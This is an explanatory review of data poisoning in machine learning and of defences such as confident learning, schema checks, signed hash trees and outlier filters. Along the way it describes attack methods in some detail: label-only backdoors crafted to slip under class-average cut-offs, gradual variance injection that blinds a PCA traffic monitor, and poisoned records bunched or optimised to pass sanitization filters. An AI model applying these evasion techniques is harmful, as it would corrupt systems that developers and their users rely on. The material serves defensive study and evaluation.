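Mislabelled pictures usually do more harm than the same number of irrelevant ones, as Rolnick and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 had already suggested. *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (2021) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10 alongside extra images with random labels. When some of the CIFAR-10 labels were already wrong, extra images of CIFAR-10 classes made the network worse, while images of unrelated subjects made it more robust.

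This is probably because an irrelevant picture doesn't contradict the correct examples. A photo of a ship labelled "dog" conflicts with every photo labelled "ship". A photo of a chair labelled "dog" may lead the network to classify chairs as dogs, but a test set of animals and vehicles contains no chairs, so the mistake doesn't affect the score.

In the newest comparison, *Forget or Fine-tune?*, Santana and Cordeiro (2026) trained a network on versions of CIFAR-10 in which 60% of the records were faulty. The network classified 95.11% of test images correctly when all the faulty records were irrelevant pictures with random labels, and 89.34% when half were irrelevant and half mislabelled. Deleting the faulty records and retraining lowered accuracy to 90.98% in the first case and 75.64% in the second. They conclude that irrelevant pictures still help a network learn to recognise visual features.

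These figures are hard to reconcile. Accuracy was also exactly 95.11% when only 30% of the records were irrelevant. According to the paper's description of its method, irrelevant pictures replaced CIFAR-10 images, but according to its results section, they were added and every original image stayed in place with its correct label. If they were added, deleting them would have restored the complete clean set, and accuracy should have stayed near 95%. If they were replacements, deletion would have left about 20,000 correct images in both cases, which doesn't explain why one retrained network scored 15 points lower than the other. The finding that mislabelled pictures do more harm agrees with earlier work, but the claim that deleting irrelevant ones lowers accuracy needs a clearer experiment.

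*Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (2025) reports the same ranking for a model that predicts a number from photos of faces. But the paper's "open-set" images were also faces, and were irrelevant only to the part of the model that received them.

Most of these experiments use randomly chosen pictures with random labels, which are unlike real errors. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019) describes a collection of 212,588 web images that people checked by hand, and notes that the wrongly labelled ones resembled correct examples more closely than images with randomly flipped labels did. An attacker could also choose irrelevant pictures that all bias the model towards the same mistake. For example, lynxes are neither of the animals in a set of cats and dogs, but they look like cats, so adding thousands of them labelled "dog" could make the model more likely to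 classify real cats as dogs. None of these experiments tested such an attack.

### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a widely used way of finding mislabelled records. It works with any classifier that gives a probability for each label:

1. Split the data into parts, four in their experiments. Train a model on three of them, have it predict the labels of the fourth, and repeat until every record has a prediction. These are called out-of-sample predictions, because the model has never seen the record and can't have memorised its label.
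2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all the records that carry its label. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. For each record, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. Count the record in a table of given labels against likely labels.
4. Remove the records that fall off the table's diagonal, where the two labels differ, and train the final model on the rest.

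In symbols, the threshold for class j is

t_j = average of p(j; x) over all records x labelled j,

where p(j; x) is the out-of-sample probability that x belongs to class j. Suppose a set contains eight photos:

| Photo | Label | What it shows | p(cat) | p(dog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | cat | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | cat | cat | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| C | cat | cat | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| D | cat | dog | 0.20 | 0.80 |
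| E | dog | dog | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| F | dog | dog | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| G | dog | chair | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| H | dog | cat | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The threshold for "cat" is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.20)/4 = 0.65, and the one for "dog" is (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.50 + 0.10)/4 = 0.60. Photo D carries the label "cat", but its probability of being a dog is 0.80, which is above 0.60, so it counts as a likely dog. The full count is:

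| Given label | Likely cat | Likely dog | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The method removes D and H, the two mislabelled photos. The chair reaches neither threshold, so the method doesn't count it. Northcutt and colleagues present this as a strength, because pictures from an "alien class" don't distort the count. But it removes only off-diagonal records, so the chair stays in the training set.

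The thresholds also keep doubtful cases from being flagged as mislabelled. If a photo labelled "cat" has probabilities of 0.45 for cat and 0.55 for dog, a program that took the likelier class would flag it. Confident learning does not flag it, because 0.55 is below the threshold for "dog".

On ImageNet, a large public image set, Northcutt and colleagues used the method to estimate that 645 pictures of missiles carried the broader label "projectile". They also proved that it finds every label error under certain conditions. One is that the chance of an error depends only on a picture's true class, not on the particular picture. Another is that most pictures in each class still carry the correct label. Accidental errors may roughly meet these conditions, but an attacker who picks individual pictures to mislabel breaks the first, and one who relabels most of a class breaks the second.

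### Rejecting pictures that fit no label

To catch the chair, a program has to ignore the label and test whether the photo resembles anything on the list. One way is to reject any photo whose highest probability is below a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.6 rejects the chair but keeps D and H, which clearly show a dog and a cat. Confident learning removes D and H but keeps the chair, so a developer may need both methods.

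Scott, Luo and Ho (2026), in *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*, found a similar division when ten participants trained a shared model on their own images. They flipped some labels at random in some runs and added visual static to some images in others. One score, based on the probability of the given label, rated a flipped CIFAR-10 record as more suspicious than a clean one 85% of the time. This score ranks records in the same order as confident learning's simplest measure. Scores that measured only the model's uncertainty about the image did no better than chance. For images with static, the best uncertainty score was right 67% of the time, against 64% for the label-based score. An image with static still belongs to its class, so this is only indirect evidence about irrelevant pictures.

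Low confidence is an unreliable sign of irrelevance because networks are often overconfident. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) measures confidence by entropy, which is zero when a network gives all the probability to one class and rises as the network spreads it more evenly. An ordinary network's entropy averaged 0.015 on inputs from known classes and 0.318 on unknown ones, but the standard deviation for unknown inputs was 0.312, so some must have scored close to known ones. Two special training methods raised the average for unknown inputs to about 2.0. However, *A novel network training approach for open set image recognition* (2021) notes that entropy can stay low for unknown images that lie close to the known classes, which makes them harder to reject than unrelated images.

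The other common test uses distance. A program converts each photo into features, averages the features of each class, and rejects a photo that is too far from every average:

reject x if the highest similarity between x and any class average is below a cut-off.

Suppose pictures of dogs and cats have a similarity of around 0.8 to the average of their own class, while a picture of a chair scores 0.20 for "dog" and 0.15 for "cat". A cut-off of 0.5 would reject the chair. A check that only chose the closer class would accept it as a dog.

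Both tests can fail if an attacker plants a group of similar pictures. Suppose the set contains 400 photos of the same kind of chair, all labelled "dog". When confident learning splits the data into four parts, about 300 of the chairs will be in the training data for each prediction, and the model may confidently label the other 100 "dog". The chairs also shift the average for "dog" towards chairs. Using features from a network trained on other data avoids the first problem but not the second.

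### An audit of deliberately wrong labels

Dey and Islam's test of a label-only backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 shows how well methods designed for accidental errors work against deliberate ones. The attacker used optimisation to choose which 1,500 of the 50,000 labels to flip. The defender had only the pictures and their labels, with no trusted examples and no warning of an attack. All three checks in the table used features from DINOv2, which was trained without these labels. Each check deleted 2,981 images in the truck attack and 2,728 in the dog attack, and Dey and Islam then trained a new network on the rest.

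| Check | Trucks as deer: backdoor success | Trucks as deer: clean test accuracy | Dogs as cats: backdoor success | Dogs as cats: clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 89.5% | 94.7% | 89.3% |
| Confident learning | 51.3% | 91.5% | 67.3% | 90.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 8.6% | 92.0% | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Class averages | 0.2% | 92.3% | 25.7% | 92.0% |

Confident learning recovered much of the lost accuracy but left the backdoor working more than half the time. A network trained on entirely correct labels scored 92.6%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could easily conclude that the audit had succeeded.

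Confident learning's detection score was also misleading. In the dog attack, it ranked a flipped image as more suspicious than a correct one 95.9% of the time, slightly better than the 95.1% for class averages. But with 48,500 correct images in the set, a score of 95% means that, on average, about 2,400 correct images rank above each flipped one. A defender deletes only the images at the top of the list, where class averages did much better. Their average precision was 0.73, compared with 0.35 for confident learning.

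Catching most of the flips can require deleting many correct images. To catch 90% of them, the class-average check had to delete 69 correct images in the truck attack and 2,082 in the dog attack. A simpler filter based on the poisoned network's own loss on each record had to delete 14,382 in the truck attack and 29,393 in the dog attack, the latter being about 61% of all the correctly labelled images. Dey and Islam found the cut-offs for these results using the true list of flips, which a real defender wouldn't have. With a cut-off that a defender could set, the class-average check caught 91.3% of the flips in the truck attack but only 67.7% in the dog attack.

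The check also does much worse against an attacker who knows about it. When Dey and Islam let the attacker choose which dog pictures to mislabel so that they stayed below the class-average cut-off, the check found only 1.4% of them, while the nearest-neighbour check found 58.5%. But avoiding detection weakened the attack. In a related test where the defender deleted 5% of the data, the backdoor worked on about 24% of dogs, down from 95% originally, and deletion accounted for only four or five percentage points of that drop. Even a network trained on correct labels classified 6% of these dogs as cats.

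DINOv2 was also unusually well suited to the task because it can classify 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly by comparing them with their neighbours, without further training. Dey and Islam warn that its features may not group medical scans or satellite images as neatly, and they didn't test any.

They counted the correct images that each check would delete but didn't separate rare kinds from common ones. The class-average check probably deletes unusual breeds of dog more often than typical ones, because it removes photos that look more like another class than their own. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so it can lose a few hundred from one class with little effect on accuracy. Dahme's traffic recordings had fewer than 200 trucks for training, so the same kind of check could remove much of that class. Counting the deletions in each class and looking at a sample before retraining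 would reveal these losses, but the reviewer would have to know what an unusual but correct example looks like.

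## Checks on raw data before scaling and feature selection

Dey and Islam's audits compared pictures using features that a network had already extracted. Some bad records are easier to catch earlier, while every field still has its original units and a traceable source. Large companies automatically check each new batch of raw training data, mainly to catch their own mistakes.

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck et al., 2019) describes the system Google uses to check its data. Hundreds of the company's product teams relied on it to check several petabytes (millions of gigabytes) a day. Google has released a free version, TensorFlow Data Validation.

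### What a schema can reject

The system compares each batch with a schema, a written description of what every field should contain. A schema for a set of loan applications might look like this:

| Field | Type | Allowed values | May be missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Whole number | 0 to 120 | No |
| Employment | Text | employed, self-employed, retired, none | No |
| Income | Number | 0 or more | In up to 5% of records |
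| Outcome (the label) | Text | repaid, defaulted | No |

An age of "forty" fails the type check, and an age of 9,000 fails the range check. If 30% of the records in a batch are missing income, the batch fails even though each record might be acceptable by itself.

Writing a schema by hand is tedious when a dataset has hundreds of fields, so the system drafts one from an early batch and the team corrects it. That batch has to be sound. If it already contains a planted value for employment, the draft will list that value as allowed, and it will stay on the list unless someone notices.

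When a later batch breaks a rule, the system alerts an engineer, describes the problem and may suggest a change to the schema that would make the batch acceptable. The engineer decides whether the data or the schema is wrong. For example, a new value for employment could come from a programming error or from an option the company added to its form. The team can keep the batch out of training until the engineer decides. An engineer who gets many false alarms may start approving the suggestions without much thought, and each approval makes the schema accept a wider range of data.

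Breck and colleagues built the system to catch accidents. In their main example, a programmer's change sets one feature to −1 whenever a lookup fails. Training doesn't crash, because −1 is a valid number, but the model performs worse for the affected users. Those users' records later become training data, so the next model learns from the error too. The researchers write that machine learning pipelines tend to "soldier on" when the data takes an unexpected form.

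In another case, the Google Play app store team found that some features were present in the training data but always missing from the live service's logs. Fixing this raised the app install rate on the store's main page by 2%. That is a good result for a data check, but it doesn't show how well the system would handle an attacker, who, unlike a bug, has a reason to keep bad data within the allowed range.

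A mislabelled input usually passes a schema check. In loan data, for example, "defaulted" is an allowed outcome even if the applicant repaid the loan. Irrelevant inputs are easier to catch if they differ measurably from relevant ones. A minimum-brightness rule would reject a black frame, for instance, but a well-lit photo of a chair would pass.

### Comparing a batch with earlier ones

Some problems show up only across many records. The system therefore also compares the distribution of each field with its distribution in earlier batches, or in the data that the live model receives. For a field with a fixed list of values, Breck and colleagues measure the largest change in any value's share:

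d = max |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of value i in the two batches. If 60% of applicants were employed last week and 52% are this week, and no other share has moved further, then d is 0.08. The researchers preferred this to more elaborate statistics because a product team can understand it and choose a sensible limit.

The formula also puts a ceiling on what a small attack can do to the measure. Suppose an attacker controls a share ε of the batch, and value i has a share of aᵢ among the attacker's records and pᵢ among the rest. Its share of the whole batch is then (1 − ε)pᵢ + εaᵢ, which differs from pᵢ by

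ε|aᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ ε.

Poisoning can't move d by more than the poisoning rate. If the team allows shares to change by one percentage point, an attacker who controls less than 1% of the records cannot trigger the alarm unless ordinary variation adds to the change.

The 48 trucks relabelled as cars in Dahme's study made up about 0.7% of the training clips, so they would have moved the shares of both labels by about 0.7 points. A limit of half a point on changes in each label's share could catch this, but it would also raise frequent false alarms. About 84% of the clips were cars, and two clean batches the size of the training set would differ by more than half a point in their share of cars roughly four times in ten by chance. A separate, tighter limit for trucks would work better, because the share of a rare class fluctuates less, but the team would have to know in advance to watch trucks.

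An attacker can also spread the change over time. If a check compares each daily batch only with the previous day's, a shift of 0.9 points a day stays under a one-point limit but adds up to nine points in ten days. Comparing each batch with a fixed older one would reveal the shift, but legitimate data drifts too, so the older batch gradually becomes a poor basis for comparison.

### One age of 9,000

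Checks on raw data can catch records that the same checks would miss after scaling. Suppose the ages in the loan data run from 18 to 90. Many training programs rescale such a field so that its values lie between 0 and 1, a step called min-max scaling:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min).

If the real ages in a dataset run from 18 to 90 and someone adds one record with an age of 9,000, min-max scaling turns 90 into (90 − 18)/(9,000 − 18), or about 0.008. All the real ages then lie between 0 and about 0.008.

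| Data | Age 18 | Age 54 | Age 90 | Injected age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ages only | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | – |
| With one age of 9,000 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 1 |
| With one age of 110 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1 |

Checking that every scaled value lies between 0 and 1 cannot reveal a bad input, because min-max scaling puts every value in that range. Applying the schema's rule to the raw ages rejects the 9,000.

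The damage the record does depends on the model. It shrinks the scaled difference between applicants aged 20 and 80 from 0.83 to less than 0.007, so age would have almost no effect in a nearest-neighbour classifier that also uses income. A decision tree would hardly be affected, because it uses only whether an age is above or below a cut-off, and scaling keeps the ages in the same order.

The later check misses the age of 9,000 because the scaling step took its limits from the poisoned batch. If the developer had fixed the limits at 18 and 90 using older, trusted data, that age would have scaled to about 125 and failed the check. The developer could also cap ages at 120 before scaling, which would leave the real ages about 70% of the scaled range. But the injected record would stay in the training set, along with whatever label the attacker gave it.

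An injected age of 110 passes both checks because it is within the schema's range and its scaled value is 1. It also does far less harm, since the real ages still cover 78% of the range. The developer could lower the limit to 100, but this would occasionally reject a genuine applicant. Range checks also can't detect a wrong age that is within the limits, such as a 70-year-old recorded as 40.

### Junk traffic in a network monitor

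An attacker who keeps every value plausible can still distort pre-processing by changing how the values vary. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) showed this with a program that monitors an internet backbone for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working.

The monitor uses principal component analysis (PCA), a common way of reducing many measurements to a few. PCA looks for the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The researchers used records from Abilene, an American research network with 12 nodes. Every five minutes it recorded the traffic on 54 links, and four directions were enough to describe most of the variation. The monitor splits each new set of readings into a part that lies along those four directions and a remainder:

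readings = average + normal part + remainder.

The monitor raises an alarm if the squared length of the remainder exceeds a threshold. It retrains every week without labels, treating the main patterns in the previous week's traffic as normal.

An attacker who plans to flood a route between two nodes sends junk traffic along it for a week beforehand. This makes the route's traffic vary more, so one of the main PCA directions shifts towards it. When the real attack comes, much of it counts as normal variation, and the remainder stays small. Because the attacker alters ordinary five-minute readings instead of adding records, the size of the attack is measured by the extra traffic on the affected links rather than by a poisoning rate.

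Rubinstein and colleagues compared three attackers. The first knew nothing about the network and sent junk at random times. The second could see traffic at the node where it entered the network, and sent more junk when that traffic was already above average. The third could see the whole network, including its future traffic, which no real attacker could do. To test the monitor, the researchers simulated a flood on each of the 144 routes in each five-minute slot of the following week.

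Without poisoning, the monitor missed 3.67% of the floods. When the second attacker raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. The all-seeing attacker raised the miss rate to 38% with the same increase in traffic, and to above 90% with an increase of about 30%, which would probably attract attention. An earlier short paper, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), reported a miss rate of 24% instead of 28% for the second attacker. It also reported that using more than four directions did not protect the monitor.

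The researchers then let the attacker spread the junk over several weeks, which they called a "Boiling Frog" attack. Before each retraining, the monitor discarded any readings it flagged as abnormal, but this did little good because a monitor trained on slightly poisoned traffic accepts slightly more poison the next week. When traffic on the affected links grew by 5% a week, the monitor missed half of the floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed over 70%. In the slower versions of the attack, it discarded only about 5% of the junk.

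Rubinstein and colleagues contrast the 5% weekly growth with the 18% increase that a one-week attacker needed to reach the same result. Three weeks of 5% growth add up to nearly 16%, so the slow attacker saves little traffic overall but avoids a sudden jump. The two figures also come from different data. The researchers simulated traffic for the slow attack because the real Abilene traffic changed so much from week to week that the monitor often worked badly even without an attack. On a real network, the monitor's unreliability might be a larger problem than the attack.

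### A monitor built on medians

The replacement they tested, also called Antidote, changes how the monitor measures variation. Ordinary PCA uses variance, which squares each reading's distance from the average, so a few extreme readings can dominate it. Antidote uses the median absolute deviation:

MAD = median of |rᵢ − median(r)|.

The readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a median of 12. Their distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and the median of those distances, the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 1. If an attacker changes the 14 to 1,000, the median and the MAD stay the same, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) rises from 1.6 to 442. An attacker has to control about half of the readings to move the MAD as far as they like. Antidote also uses a kind of median to centre the data and medians to set its alarm threshold.

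On clean traffic, Antidote did almost as well as ordinary PCA. When both were poisoned with the same amount of junk, Antidote missed about half as many floods. After ten weeks of the slow attack, in which the junk grew by 2% a week, ordinary PCA missed more than half of the floods and Antidote missed fewer than a fifth. When the junk grew faster, Antidote rejected more of it as abnormal, so the attack became less effective after a few weeks.

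The all-seeing attacker, the most dangerous to ordinary PCA, did the least damage to Antidote. This offers limited reassurance, because that attacker had tailored the junk to ordinary PCA and the researchers did not test one who had tailored it to Antidote.

### Fifteen files that change the choice of features

Feature selection also depends on the training data. A developer with hundreds of possible features often uses a program to select the most useful ones, and poisoned data can change which ones it selects. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (2015), Xiao, Biggio and colleagues tested this on a detector for malicious PDF files. The detector's features were counts of 114 keywords in each file's internal structure.

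They compared three standard methods, all of which fit a weighted sum of the features to the labels while penalising large weights:

minimise (1/n) Σ ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λΩ(w).

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's score for file i, yᵢ is the file's label, w is the list of weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty Ω. LASSO penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so drops those features. Ridge regression penalises the sum of their squares, which shrinks the weights but rarely makes any of them zero. The elastic net combines the two penalties.

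The researchers trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000 and averaged the results of five such runs. The simulated attacker added files to the training set, using an optimisation program to choose the keyword counts that would do the most harm. With 75 added files, a fifth of the enlarged training set, LASSO's error rose from 2% to 20%. The other two methods did slightly better. An attacker who had no access to the training files, and prepared the attack on 300 similar ones, did about as much damage.

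The choice of features gave way much sooner. To measure it, Xiao and colleagues took the k features with the largest weights before and after the attack and counted how many, r, were in both lists. They then corrected for chance:

I = (rd − k²) / (k(d − k)),

where d is the total number of features. The index is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they overlap no more than random lists would. With 114 keywords and lists of 30, random lists share about eight. For LASSO, the index fell almost to zero when less than 5% of the training set was poisoned, which means 15 added files at most. The detector's list of important keywords had become nearly worthless as a description of real malware.

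Ridge regression kept its list of features more stable. Xiao and colleagues think this is because it spreads the weight over more features, so each training file has less influence on any one of them. They did not test a method designed to resist poisoning, but suggested robust versions of LASSO as future work. They also left open how the result depends on the size of the training set, and 300 files is very few for 114 features.

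In the experiment, the researchers capped every keyword count at 20 before scaling, the kind of range limit a schema would set. The cap did not reduce accuracy on clean data. They note that without it, an attacker could repeat a keyword without limit and influence the training at will. The cap blocked extreme counts, but the attack still succeeded within the permitted range.

The attack needed careful optimisation, though. A crude attack, tried for comparison, copied random training files and flipped their labels, and it raised the error far less. The result is therefore more evidence of the danger from skilled attackers than of the danger from inadequate data.

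### Signatures and hash trees

Other checks examine a record's provenance, meaning where it came from and who has handled it since, rather than its content. The simplest uses a list of approved sources. The list needs regular review because a source can change hands, as the expired domains in Carlini and colleagues' study did.

Hashes reveal changes to a file only if the stored hashes are safe. Someone who can edit both the label file and the list of hashes can replace both. A digital signature prevents this. The person responsible for the file uses a secret key to compute a signature from its hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the file. Without the secret key, an intruder can't produce a valid signature for an altered file. Dahme proposes this protection for label files in the vehicle-sound study.

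One hash for a whole dataset shows that something has changed but not what. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, can locate the change. For four records, the program first hashes each record together with its label, then hashes the results in pairs:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄).

The owner signs only the root. If someone later changes the label of record 3 from "truck" to "car", h₃, h₃₄ and the root all change. A checker who has the original tree sees that the root differs, finds that h₁₂ still matches but h₃₄ doesn't, and follows the mismatch down to record 3. Adding or deleting a record also changes the root. In a dataset of a million records, the path from a record to the root has only 20 steps, so a user can confirm that one record belongs to the signed set with about 20 extra hashes instead of downloading everything. The program must hash the label with the rest of the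 record, or an attacker could change the label without affecting the tree.

As with Dahme's label files, a valid signature doesn't show that the data was correct when someone signed it. The spoofed Android apps, for example, would already have had false labels by then. An insider with the secret key can also sign false labels.

Signing can start earlier, with each labeller signing every batch of work. A developer who later finds false labels can then see who submitted them and review everything else that person submitted. This helps more with clean-up than with prevention.

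### What official texts require

In May 2025, the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI published the guidance *AI Data Security* with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift. The agencies recommend that organisations record where their data came from in a signed log that lets users add entries but not change old ones. They also recommend hashing data in storage and in transit, digitally signing the original data, and having each later revision signed by the person who made it.

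Under the guidance, developers should check signatures, look for anomalies during pre-processing, and clean the data before every round of training or fine-tuning. The guidance is voluntary and sets no required error rate or detection rate for these checks, so an organisation could follow it even with a nearest-neighbour filter that deletes half of a rare class.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but the relevant articles apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to hire people or assess their creditworthiness. Article 10 requires providers to manage how they collect, label and clean their data. Their datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. This covers both accidental and planted labelling errors. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent,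 detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data, which it calls data poisoning.

Neither article applies to these systems yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, moved the start date from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). A lender in the EU that trains a credit model on the loan data above would have until December 2027 to comply. An ordinary spam filter isn't on the high-risk list, so its developer would have no duty under either article.

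## Outlier filters tested against attackers who know them

A developer who cleans the data as the agencies recommend may still face an attacker who knows how the cleaning works. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2022), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed poisoned records to get past five common outlier filters, which remove the training records that look least like the rest. On a set of emails, adding three poisoned records for every 100 clean ones raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%.

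### Five filters

Each filter scores every record and discards the highest-scoring records in each class. The developer chooses what share of each class to discard. In the table, x is a record's list of features, y is its label, and μ_y is the class centre, the average of all records with that label.

| Filter | Score | Records with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre | ‖x − μ_y‖ | Those far from the average of their labelled class |
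| Slab | Size of (μ₁ − μ₂) · (x − μ_y) | Those far from that average along the line joining the two class centres |
| Training loss | ℓ(θ; x, y) | Those that a model θ, trained on all the data, fits badly |
| Low-rank reconstruction | ‖x − BBᵀx‖ | Those that a few main patterns in the data, B, cannot reproduce |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance from x to its fifth-nearest record | Those with few others close by |

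The slab filter is named for the region it keeps, between two parallel planes. It checks records only along the direction that separates the classes, so if that direction is colourfulness, a grey chair labelled "dog" can pass. The loss filter resembles confident learning, except that its model has already trained on the records it scores. Low-rank reconstruction measures the same kind of remainder as the Abilene traffic monitor.

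Crude mislabelled inputs stand out on the first three scores. A parrot photo labelled "dog" is far from the average dog, and a model trained on mostly correct labels gives "dog" a low probability for it, so its loss is high. The last two scores don't use the label. They miss an ordinary parrot photo labelled "dog" because it is close to other parrot photos, but they might catch a black frame or a record with absurd values.

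Koh and colleagues tested the common filters against existing attacks, none of which was designed to evade filters, and the filters defeated them all.

### Bunching records just inside the limit

Koh and colleagues got past the nearest-neighbour filter by placing poisoned records close together, so that each had near neighbours. Bunching also helps against low-rank reconstruction, because features that many records share are more likely to be among the main patterns. They proved that against a two-class linear SVM or logistic regression, an attack that repeats only two distinct records can be as effective as one that uses more. Optimising only two records also saves computing time. Deduplication would remove exact copies, so a real attacker would have to vary them slightly.

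Bunching does little against the two filters based on class centres, since a few records hardly move an average. Against these filters, the attacker uses a program to search for the most harmful records that score just below the cut-off.

The loss filter requires a less direct approach:

1. Find a decoy, a set of model parameters that fits the training data well but makes many mistakes on test data.
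2. Look for records that would make training produce the decoy.
3. Use only records that the decoy itself fits well.

The filter then trains its own model on the poisoned data. If the attack works, that model resembles the decoy and gives the attacker's records a low loss.

### A filter that moves with the data

All five filters take their settings from data that may already contain poison. Suppose a dataset contains 100 dog photos and 100 parrot photos, each with a colourfulness score from 0 to 10. The dogs average 2 and the parrots 8. A filter rejects any photo labelled "dog" that is more than 3 points from the "dog" average, so it accepts scores up to 5 and rejects a typical parrot mislabelled as a dog.

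Now an attacker adds m photos labelled "dog", all with the same score p. The "dog" average becomes (200 + mp)/(100 + m), and the added photos pass if

p ≤ 5 + 0.03m.

| Photos added | As a share of the clean set | "Dog" average afterwards | Highest score that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 3% | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| 60 | 30% | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 50% | 5.0 | 8.0 |

This check would reject a single parrot labelled "dog", but 100 of them pass together. The filter also starts rejecting real dogs that score below 2, which could be half of all the real dogs.

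Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested outlier filters on handwritten 1s and 7s. When the filter used the true class centres, which no real developer has, they calculated that no attack with 30% poison could push a linear SVM's error above about 7%. With centres estimated from the poisoned data instead, the same amount of poison raised the error to 40%, but they could still guarantee a low error at 5% poison or less. Their calculations assume that the training set is large enough to represent the test data and that the filter removes little of importance from the clean records.

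A developer can avoid the problem by estimating the centres from a small trusted sample and keeping them fixed. In the dog example, the limit would then stay at 5 no matter how many photos the attacker added.

### Spam and film reviews

With only 3% poison, the centre in the example barely moves, so that shift probably explains little of what happened to the spam classifier. Koh and colleagues trained linear SVMs on emails from the Enron collection and on IMDB film reviews labelled as positive or negative. With the filters in place, 3% poison raised the error on the reviews from 12% to 29%.

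Steinhardt and colleagues had already raised the error on the same reviews from 12% to 23% with 3% poison, against a filter that used the true centres. They attribute this to the large number of features, most of which are irrelevant to whether a review is favourable. A text classifier typically has a separate feature for each word. Changing 10,000 features by 0.01 each moves a record only 1 unit from the centre. But a linear model adds up its weighted features, so if the weights are equal, those changes can shift the score as much as a 100-unit change in one feature would.

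Attackers could do much less damage on data with well-separated classes. On the 1s and 7s, and on a set of dog and fish photos, none of the attacks that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised the error above 4% when the filter used the true centres, even with 30% poison. A filter's success on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

Developers often penalise large weights so that no single record has much influence on the model. Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty can make an attack more effective, because the model becomes less able to fit the few poisoned records. Presumably, a less flexible model has to move its whole decision boundary to accommodate those records, which changes its answers elsewhere.

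Koh and colleagues gave their attacker the clean training data, the test data and full knowledge of the training procedure, but the attack remained strong without the test data. The attack also had to produce whole-number word counts, so they rounded them. Someone could write an email to match these counts, though it might read as nonsense. These records took far more effort to design than inadequate data does, so the results show how filters can fail but give little indication of how often inadequate data gets through.

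### Neural networks lose less

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) compares crude and crafted poison on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets, each time adding poison equal to 3% of the training data. The crude poison consisted of mislabelled images, while the crafted poison consisted of correctly labelled images altered by a second neural network. The table gives accuracy on clean test images and the percentage points lost to each attack.

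| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without poison | Lost to wrong labels | Lost to crafted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 92.35 | 1.52 | 2.79 |
| MNIST | Simple neural network | 98.04 | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 99.13 | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | 69.44 | 0.45 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 0.16 | 5.54 |

ResNet-18 is a deep convolutional network, which means it applies the same small pattern detectors across a whole image. The wrong labels added 16 mistakes on 10,000 test images, too few to distinguish from chance. The crafted images added 554, which roughly doubled the network's error. A similar share of poison did more damage to the linear spam classifier, which lost 21 points.

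Crafting the images for ResNet-18 took 162 hours on eight graphics processors, while flipping labels took almost no time. Lu and colleagues also found that older attacks, which their designers had tested on small samples, were weaker on larger training sets even when the share of poison stayed the same.

Their label-flipping rule for MNIST is flawed because it replaces each digit y with 10 − y, which leaves every 5 correctly labelled and turns 0 into 10, a label that doesn't exist. In another test, they added as many flipped images as there were clean ones, and the two networks lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points of accuracy. If they used the same rule, most digits would have had equal numbers of right and wrong labels, and accuracy should have fallen much further. Flips spread evenly over the other digits would better explain the small loss, which would then agree with Rolnick and colleagues'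 work on random labels.

Filters did little against the crafted images. On MNIST, removing the 3% of records with the highest loss reduced the damage to the simple network from 1.50 points to 1.49. Another filter, Sever, examines gradients, which describe how each record would change the model's parameters, and removes records that stand out in the direction where the gradients vary most. Lu and colleagues say that Sever significantly reduced the attack's effectiveness, but the simple network still lost 1.32 points.

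### What the attacker has to see

Lu and colleagues' attacker had the training data and knew which model the victim would use. Knowing the model mattered less when the attacker crafted images against a suitable substitute. Images crafted against the convolutional network lowered the simple network's accuracy by 1.47 points, almost as much as images made for that network. Images crafted against logistic regression lowered it by only 0.12 points.

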